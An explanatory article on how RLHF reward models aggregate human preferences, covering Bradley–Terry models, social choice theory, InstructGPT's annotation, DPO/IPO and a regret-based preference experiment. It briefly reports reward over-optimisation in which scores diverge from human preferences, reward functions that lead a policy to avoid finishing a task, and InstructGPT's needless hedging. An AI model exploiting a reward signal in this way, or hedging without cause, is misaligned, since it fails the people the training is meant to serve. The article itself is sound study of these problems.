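# How human preferences are turned into reward models, and what social choice theory says about it

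## Turning comparisons into scores and rankings into group decisions

A reward model is a function that gives each response a language model makes to a prompt a single number, called its score. Developers fit the function to judgments made by people called annotators, most often choices between two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the systems that use it.

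Annotators disagree, but a reward model gives each response only one score. Fitting the model therefore combines many people's judgments into one, whether or not anyone intended it to. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes reward modelling a matter for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The field dates back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in 18th-century France. The mathematics for turning one person's choices into numbers, by contrast, comes from economics and psychology.

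A measured preference is the choice an annotator made, given a particular question and interface, while a value is what the person cares about or would endorse on reflection. Measured preferences are supposed to indicate values but sometimes do so badly. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone taking Doritos every time they are on offer. The pantry's software infers that the person prefers Doritos, when they may just be giving in to habit.

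### One person's preferences as numbers

A person has a preference ordering over three responses, A, B and C, if her comparisons are complete and transitive. Completeness means that she can compare any two responses, though she may find them equally good. Transitivity means that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C. Such an ordering can be represented by utilities, which are numbers for how good each option is for one person. Utilities are ordinal if only their order matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 carry the same information. With cardinal utilities, the sizes of the gaps also matter, so they can express that A beats B by a lot and B beats C by a little.

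In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to derive cardinal utilities from preferences. According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, their innovation was to start from preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, never changes which one she prefers.

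Continuity also gives us a way to measure utility. We set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0, then offer the person a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. We raise the chance of A until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 0.8, B has a utility of 0.8. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, and we choose them separately for each person. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

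Philosophers have doubts about the conditions too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, because rationality constrains the judgments a person has, but she need not have one about everything. The usual reply is to propose a weaker condition, that the missing preferences could be filled in without breaking the other rules. An annotator who has not formed a preference between two responses but must pick one fills in the gap, and the recorded choice looks the same as one made with firm conviction.

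### Inconsistency as a ruler

Annotators almost always choose between two texts rather than between lotteries, and a single choice shows only which text they prefer, not by how much. Psychologists found a way to estimate the size of that gap from how inconsistently people choose.

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions will not always give the same answer. He proposed that each specimen produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates from one occasion to the next. These fluctuations often reverse the verdict when two specimens are close in quality but rarely when they are far apart, so the share of judgments that go each way indicates the distance between them. Thurstone defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, and acknowledged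 that the scale was "at best an artificial construct". In the simplest of his five cases, where every specimen's impression fluctuates equally, the proportion of judgments directly determines the distance.

Ernst Zermelo reached a similar model in 1929 while working out how to rate players from tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the formula in the form that reward modelling uses. Write r(y) for the score of response y, and P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that y wins a comparison with y′. Then

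P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))] = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and beats C with probability σ(2), or 0.88. B beats C with probability 0.73, because the gap is again 1. Adding 100 to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, and so the probabilities too. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the score of another response. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, and no amount of such data would be enough to tell whether a 2 on one prompt is better than a 1 on another.

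The unit of the scores is a convention, like the zero. If u(y) is the utility of a response to a person, a fuller version of the formula is P(y ≻ y′) = σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where β, the choice sharpness, measures how strongly a difference in utility affects choices. If A has utility 2 and B has utility 1, A beats B 73 per cent of the time when β = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when β = 5. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the utility gap, so a wide gap between fitted scores can come from a strong preference or from a weak one that the person follows consistently.

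Two later results gave the formula a rationale. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce showed that a rule of this type follows from one assumption, his choice axiom, under which the relative chance of picking one option over another does not depend on what other options are available. In 1974, Daniel McFadden set the model within random utility theory, in which a person chooses the option with the highest sum of true utility and random error. If the errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities exactly match the Bradley–Terry formula.

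Luce's axiom has a well-known counterexample. A commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under the axiom, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a probability of one third. Intuitively, the probability of taking the car should stay at one half.

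The Bradley–Terry formula can also represent only some patterns of choice. Its odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2.7 to 1 and B beats C at 2.7 to 1, A must beat C at 7.4 to 1, which is the 0.88 probability from before. Ten responses have 45 pairwise win probabilities, and the model has only nine free numbers to fit them. It cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern, as Fang and colleagues point out, because three options that each beat the next in a circle have no consistent order.

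The model also has to assume that the more consistently annotators choose a response, the more strongly they prefer it. This is often true, but not always. Suppose two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake. Nearly every annotator will pick the clean one, and a win rate of 99 per cent translates into a score gap of 4.6, more than twice the distance from A to C above, though hardly anyone cares much about the mistake.

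### From comparisons to a trained language model

RLHF puts this machinery to work in three steps.

First, a developer samples responses from a language model, usually one already trained on example answers, and annotators mark which of two responses they prefer. If annotators rank a longer list, the developer often splits the ranking into pairs.

Second, the developer fits the reward model, usually itself a language model fine-tuned to output a number. For each recorded comparison on a prompt x, with y⁺ the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected, the fit incurs a loss of

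log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the model computes each score from the text of the prompt and response, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

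Third, the developer trains the language model against those scores. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, the language model is a policy, written π. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the policy's average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_base, the model before this step, and the weight τ sets how strongly that penalty counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under π_base, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero if nothing has changed. Some penalty is prudent because the annotators judged only a sparse sample of responses, and scores far from that sample are extrapolations.

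The best policy under this objective, π(y | x), is proportional to π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Suppose the base model produces A, B and C equally often, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 as before. At τ = 1, the trained model produces A 67 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 9 per cent. At τ = 0.1, it produces A practically always. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a small error in how the reward model combines judgments can cause a large error in what the trained model produces.

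### Many people's rankings and one decision

With many annotators, P(y ≻ y′) can also mean the share of a population that prefers y to y′, or the win rate. Rules for group decisions differ in how they use win rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates, which we can treat as 21 annotators and four responses. Three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D from best to worst; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. The table shows how many annotators prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

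| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Total | Majority wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | −3 |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 44 | +1 |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 38 | +3 |
| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 20 | −1 |

A response that a majority prefers to each of the others is a Condorcet winner. Here it is C, which beats B by a single vote. Copeland's rule ranks responses by their record in majority contests, as in the last column, and so always puts a Condorcet winner first. Borda looked at margins instead. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the others, which for B is 44 out of a possible 63, or 0.70, and for C is 0.60. Borda's rule picks B. (Bradley–Terry scores, fitted to enough data, come out in Borda's order.)

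People have argued for more than two centuries over which of the two should win. Defenders of Condorcet note that a majority would vote to replace B with C, while C would survive a challenge from any rival. The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda using one of Condorcet's own examples, in which 81 voters prefer A to B by 41 to 40 but B has the higher Borda total. He sets aside groups of voters whose rankings form balanced circles, arguing that their opinions cancel out. The remaining 48 voters favour B by 28 to 20. The dispute depends on whether balanced groups really cancel out, because no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can ignore them.

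Balanced groups cause trouble for majorities because of a discovery of Condorcet's. Let three annotators rank three responses:

- the first A, B, C
- the second B, C, A
- the third C, A, B

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each annotator's own ranking is consistent. Whichever response the group picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative. A Bradley–Terry model fit to these choices gives all three responses equal scores, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the actual split is two to one.

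How often cycles occur depends on how opinions are distributed among voters. If every ranking is equally likely, seven voters choosing among five candidates produce a cycle 21.5 per cent of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. Real opinions are more structured, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites work showing that even small systematic departures from the equal-likelihood assumption can make cycles much rarer. Cycles cannot occur if the options can be ordered from left to right, every voter likes options less the further they lie from that voter's favourite on either side, and the number of voters is odd.

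In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. He laid down axioms, properties that an acceptable rule must have, and looked for rules that have them all. The input to an Arrow-style rule is one ranking per person, ties allowed, and the output is one ranking for the group, ties again allowed. Strength of preference never enters, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The conditions, in the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), are these:

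- Unrestricted domain: the rule handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

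Arrow's theorem is that with more than two alternatives, and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting on each pair fails social ordering, as the cycle shows. Borda's rule fails independence. Suppose three annotators rank four responses A, B, C, X, two rank them B, C, A, X, and two rank them C, A, B, X. With three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth, A gets 15, B gets 14 and C gets 13. Suppose the last four annotators then rank X higher, two switching to B, C, X, A and two to C, X, A, B. Every annotator still ranks A, B and C in the same order relative to one another, but C now has 13 points, B has 12 and A has 11, reversing the group's order of the three.

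Economists have drawn different conclusions from the theorem. Amartya Sen took it to show that rankings contain too little information for social decisions, and he studied what becomes possible when comparable measures of welfare are added. Reward models output numbers and are trained on scattered comparisons, so applying the theorem to them requires further argument.

### Noise and disagreement

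People combine judgments for two different purposes. One is to settle a question that has a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a proof is valid. Each judgment is a noisy report of the same fact. Condorcet's jury theorem covers the case of two options. If each person is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more reliable than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three people is right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people is right about 98 per cent of the time. The result depends on both assumptions. If people are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse, and if they all copy a few opinion leaders, the majority is no more reliable than those leaders.

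The other purpose is to settle a disagreement that would remain even if everybody were fully informed and thinking clearly. Some people want blunt answers and others want gentle ones, and no fact makes either side mistaken. Averaging their preferences then decides who gets their way rather than removing error. The rule has to be justified by its fairness or by the satisfaction it produces, and headcounts can be a misleading measure of satisfaction. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer one response, with a gain of 1 unit each, and 40 strongly prefer the other, with a gain of 3 units each. The majority's choice produces 60 units and the minority's produces 120, if units can be compared between people at all.

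The same comparison data can come from annotators who agree or from annotators who are divided. If 70 per cent of choices favour y over y′, each annotator may be picking y seven times in ten, or 70 per cent of them may always pick y while the rest never do. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of 0.85 in both cases. Thurstone saw the difficulty in 1927. His law applied in the first place to one observer judging repeatedly, and he thought it safe to extend it to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. Standard RLHF routinely makes that extension, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Asking the same annotators the same question again would help to tell the two cases apart, but a dataset with one judgment per annotator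 for each pair contains no such repeats.

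## InstructGPT: many annotators' rankings, one score

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI trained from its earlier model GPT-3. It made the three-step procedure described above standard practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses over GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters over those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

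Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program attempting a task and asked which was better. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the answers, and about an hour of judgments was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. They counted a tie as half a win for each side, dropped pairs that people could not compare, and allowed for a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their annotators marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. InstructGPT extended the approach to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed, and its loss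 omits both the half-wins and the allowance for random answers.

### The annotators and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. To be screened, applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time on the flagging and the ranking, so the group leaned towards the researchers' judgment from the start. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey about themselves, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

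OpenAI's written instructions told annotators to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Annotators had to infer what the user wanted and, in borderline cases, ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because it cared most about those. The reward model was therefore trained on preferences that followed a different order of priorities from OpenAI's own.

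Instructions to annotators could also have unintended effects on the model's behaviour. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such hedging by telling annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

### From a ranking to a loss

For each prompt, an annotator saw four to nine responses. The annotator rated each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all, with ties encouraged. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. If an annotator ranked A first, tied B and C for second, and ranked D last, the developers kept five pairs and dropped the tied pair.

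The loss given earlier follows from the Bradley–Terry formula in a few lines. Let d = r_chosen − r_rejected be the score gap for one recorded choice, which then has probability σ(d). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The best scores make that product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each choice contributes

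−log σ(d) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))).

(The equation printed in Lambert and colleagues lacks the inner minus sign. Minimising that version would push the rejected responses to the top.)

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each choice raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Its size is 1 − σ(d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.88 when the rejected response is 2 points ahead and 0.12 when the chosen one is. The slope never reaches zero, so if the same response wins every time, training keeps widening the gap.

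The derivation assumed independent choices, but the six pairs from one ranking are not separate judgments. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. A ranking also can't record a cycle, such as when someone would choose A over B, B over C and C over A if asked about each pair separately.

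### How far annotators agreed

The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. To test the reward model, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the group left out and 72.4 per cent on the groups used for training. The small drop suggests that the scores don't just reflect a few people's quirks, though all five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions.

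An accuracy of 72.4 per cent is hard to judge because the best possible accuracy depends on how annotators' disagreements are spread across pairs. If every pair split the annotators 84 to 16, two annotators would agree about 73 per cent of the time, and a perfect reward model could match 84 per cent of choices. If annotators were instead unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree about as often, but no reward model could match more than about 73 per cent of choices.

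Several judgments on each pair would help separate these cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, so by the researchers' standard, some of the disagreement was noise. They still usually collected one judgment per pair so they could cover more pairs, and OpenAI did the same for most InstructGPT comparisons because of cost.

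### What the score leaves out

By the time a ranking reaches the loss, it has lost at least four kinds of information.

Rankings don't record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. A response rated 7 beating one rated 1 is recorded the same way as a 7 beating a 6. Thurstone proposed inferring the difference from how inconsistent repeated choices are, but reward-modelling datasets typically compare each response only once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. The gap between two responses' scores therefore depends largely on how the network generalises from similar texts.

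**Ties.** Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 80 call it a tie, 15 choose A and 5 choose B. Dropping the ties gives A 75 per cent of the wins and a fitted gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each response, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, gives A 55 per cent and a gap of 0.20.

Annotators may rank a response lower because it is false, rude or too long. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions recorded some of these reasons, but the reward model's loss function does not use those answers.

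**Who chose.** The function r(x, y) takes a prompt and a response as input and nothing about the annotator. If two people always disagree about bluntness, the fit can only settle on a compromise. (A later section works out which voting rule that compromise amounts to.)

Other ways of asking would preserve some of this information. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert compares several that developers have used.

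| Format | What the developer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two responses | Which one is better | By how much; whether the annotator was indifferent; whether both are bad |
| Five-point comparison with a tie in the middle | Which is better, roughly by how much, or that they are level | Whether two annotators mean the same thing by "much better" |
| Eight-point comparison without a tie, as for early Claude models | Which is better and roughly by how much | Whether the annotator was indifferent |
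| Thumbs up or down on one response | Whether it met this person's standard | How high the standard was; which of two approved responses is better |

A generous annotator and a harsh one may give the same response opposite thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Forced choice avoids this problem because each annotator compares two responses, so their generosity or harshness applies to both and cancels out. A graded comparison keeps this advantage and also records how strongly the annotator prefers one response, provided annotators use the scale consistently, which the re-rating study below examines. According to Lambert, though, almost everyone converts graded comparisons into a chosen and a rejected response before training, so the added detail seldom reaches the reward model.

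### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as the same thing, and uses preferences where reinforcement learning theory expects rewards. In control engineering, a cost is a measurable quantity, such as the energy a machine uses, and engineers can often work out its best achievable value. The idea of a reward comes from the psychology of animal learning, where it is a signal that strengthens a behaviour. Reinforcement learning theory treats reward as a fixed function, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same amount. A preference is a person's judgment, which may change over time, depend on how a screen presents the options, or be about the person's other preferences.

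They list four assumptions, which come from established theory, and six presumptions, which are habits of practice. InstructGPT bears them out unevenly.

| Premise | How it fares in InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| *Assumption:* human preferences exist | Annotators agreed far more often than chance, so they were responding to something in the texts. OpenAI's instructions supplied part of it. |
| *Assumption:* all preferences can be measured | OpenAI stopped asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", because annotators had to guess too much about its eventual use. |
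| *Assumption:* a higher score means better behaviour | This holds up to a point. When Stiennon and colleagues trained hard against an early reward model, its scores ended up running opposite to annotators' preferences. |
| *Assumption:* an optimal solution exists | One does for the fitted score with a KL penalty. Whether it is best for people depends on the score. |
| *Presumption:* finite data is enough to reach it | Rankings on 33,000 prompts produced a model that predicted 72 per cent of choices. |
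| *Presumption:* shifts in time and context do no harm | OpenAI changed the order of priorities between training and evaluation, and the score cannot depend on which order applies. |
| *Presumption:* pairwise preferences can stand for values | Annotators judged on behalf of a user they never met, without seeing where the response would appear. |
| *Presumption:* one model can represent many people | Ouyang and colleagues doubted it. They suggested that when a text mostly affects a minority group, its members' judgments might deserve more weight. |
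| *Presumption:* only the collected data carries preferences | This is false here. The reward model started from a version of GPT-3 that already had its own training. |
| *Presumption:* training extracts preferences evenly | More than 96 per cent of the data was in English, so scores in other languages rest on very little. |

An optimiser can still maximise a fitted reward model even though rewards and preferences are distinct, because the model is a fixed function like any other. But the distinction removes the reason to believe that the maximum is something people want. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned their language model to a particular group of annotators, who worked under researchers' instructions on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

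### What the fit recovers when the formula is wrong

No one expects the Bradley–Terry formula to describe real annotators exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fitted scores mean when it does not. Let p be the true rate at which y beats y′ in the data, and q the rate that the fitted scores predict. Apart from constants, they proved, the usual loss equals the average over all compared pairs of

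p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between two win rates. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model whose win rates are closest to those in the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

That weighting can decide the result. In the earlier Condorcet cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the scores are equal. If A and C are compared only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fitted scores put A first and C last, and predict that A beats C 74 per cent of the time, although C wins two times in three. If B and C are instead the pair that is rarely compared, C comes first. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how often the developer has each pair compared.

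More data does not fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two populations with the same best-fitting scores, one that fits the formula and one that does not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the estimated scores converged on the same values in both populations. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first population, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second.

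Sun and colleagues object that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so it doesn't need accurate win rates. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected, and using its output as the score. Their argument holds when a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It doesn't hold for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gap between two responses' scores determines how far the language model shifts towards the higher-scoring one. It also doesn't help when preferences form a cycle, because no order can then match all of them.

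### Training without a separate reward model

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is laborious, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip both, known as DPO. It takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the score:

r(x, y) = τ log[π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)] + τ log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1.

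*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next step, which is to put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two scores matters there, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a margin

m = τ log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_base(y⁺ | x)] − τ log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_base(y⁻ | x)],

and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), the same as before with m in place of the score gap. The developer adjusts the language model directly until the recorded choices become probable. With almost no tuning, DPO matched or beat existing RLHF methods in the original experiments. The reward model has not really gone away, since every response still has an implicit score, τ log(π/π_base). Lambert and colleagues add that without a separate reward model, the values built into a system become harder to inspect.

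DPO also has the formula's problem with one-sided choices. At τ = 0.1, training must multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion to predict a 90 per cent win rate. If the dataset compares the pair only once, the observed win rate is 100 per cent, and the loss keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) removes this incentive. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give, its loss is (m − 1)², which is smallest at a margin of exactly 1 and penalises overshooting. At τ = 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. When annotators split, with a share p choosing y, the margin that minimises the average loss for that pair is 2p − 1. The two methods then aim for quite different margins:

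| Share choosing y | DPO's margin | IPO's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 |

IPO therefore drops the logistic curve, so a response that wins 99 per cent of comparisons because its rival has a spelling mistake no longer gains an enormous lead in score. Like DPO, IPO still gives each response one implicit score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. It also receives no more information than DPO about who made each choice.

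### Preference models in 2026

Developers now have several sources of reward besides human comparisons. For mathematics and programming, they can use a program that checks the answer or runs tests on the code. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no correct answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Automatic checks can also produce comparisons. A developer can ask a model to describe the ocean with and without the instruction to write in lowercase, use a few lines of code to confirm which response is in lowercase, and record that one as chosen. Lambert says these pairs can work better in such narrow areas than pairs that someone judged for quality.

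A written rubric can be used to grade some responses that a test can't settle but that aren't purely a matter of taste. It lists criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect, and a grader marks the response against each. The marks record reasons that a bare choice between responses leaves out. InstructGPT's annotators already had criteria of this kind in their instructions but weighed them case by case, whereas whoever writes a rubric with numerical weights decides the trade-offs in advance for everyone.

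The grader is often another language model, and such AI judges can also replace annotators in pairwise comparisons. The developer can then fit a reward model to the judge's choices with the same loss. Lambert and colleagues warned in 2023 that this could move training further from what people prefer. Replacing annotators with models also complicates evaluation. Pukdee and colleagues tested reward models trained on four public datasets, but they took the correct answers from an existing reward model, so their best result, 82 per cent, measures agreement with that model.

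Businesses still pay for human comparisons. Arena, which grew out of a public leaderboard where people choose between two chatbots' answers, began selling comparison tests to businesses and reached roughly $100 million in annualised revenue within about eight months.

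## The regret experiment: what a single comparison expresses

InstructGPT's annotators compared finished responses, whereas people in Christiano and colleagues' earlier experiments compared clips of a program partway through its task. A person may prefer a clip for what happens in it or for where it leads, and the meaning of a score fitted to people's choices depends on the reason. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested which reason better explains people's choices.

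### Reward collected or ground lost

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people compare partial return, the sum R of the rewards collected within each segment. For two segments a and b,

P(a ≻ b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with R as the score. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V be the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. If chance plays no part,

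regret(a) = V(start of a) − [R(a) + V(end of a)],

P(a ≻ b) = σ(regret(b) − regret(a)).

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step and stands five steps from its destination, so V is −5. In segment a it drives two steps towards the destination, and in segment b two steps away. The van scores −2 in both segments, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose each equally often. After segment a, the van has three steps left, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After segment b, it has seven left, and its regret is 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose segment a 98 per cent of the time.

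The two models can also favour different segments. Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. Only the second car has lost points so far, so partial return favours the first, but regret favours the second because it avoided the crash.

When outcomes involve chance, the regret formula uses the expected result of each action rather than what happened. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it still counts as a mistake if the ticket was a bad bet.

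### The delivery task

Researchers normally can't check an inferred reward function against the one in a person's head. Knox and colleagues got around this by teaching participants the rewards. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to drive a van around a 10-by-10 grid, with points presented as dollars. Each step cost $1, or $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip.

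Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers dropped "can't tell" answers and excluded participants who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

On choices held out from the fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 57 per cent, and partial return about 54, so neither model predicted individual choices very well. In a more direct check, using pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still leaned towards the segment that left the van better placed, which partial return can't explain.

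The researchers also fitted a reward function under each model, computed the best policy for it, and scored that policy by the true rewards. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The comparison favored the partial return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than driving at random.

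These results all come from one toy task with a known goal. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they judge work outside their expertise.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what a developer could learn from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments. They call a choice model identifiable if any reward function that fits this data as well as possible has the same best policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so the top-ranked segments show the best actions in each situation.

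Partial return fails this test in several settings. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 otherwise, while a safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. People who choose by partial return without error rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. Their choices reveal only the order of the outcomes (an ordinal utility), so they can't settle whether to gamble, which depends on how much better or worse each outcome is (a cardinal utility).

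Tasks that can end early cause a different failure. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. But if each step originally lost 1 point, it now earns 1, so the van gets the most reward by never reaching its destination.

Partial return nevertheless works well in practice, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people choose by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the fitted "reward" for each action is really its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any situation then scores zero and every other action scores less, so maximising the score still leads to the right behaviour. However, fitting errors can make a policy rush to end a task or avoid ending it.

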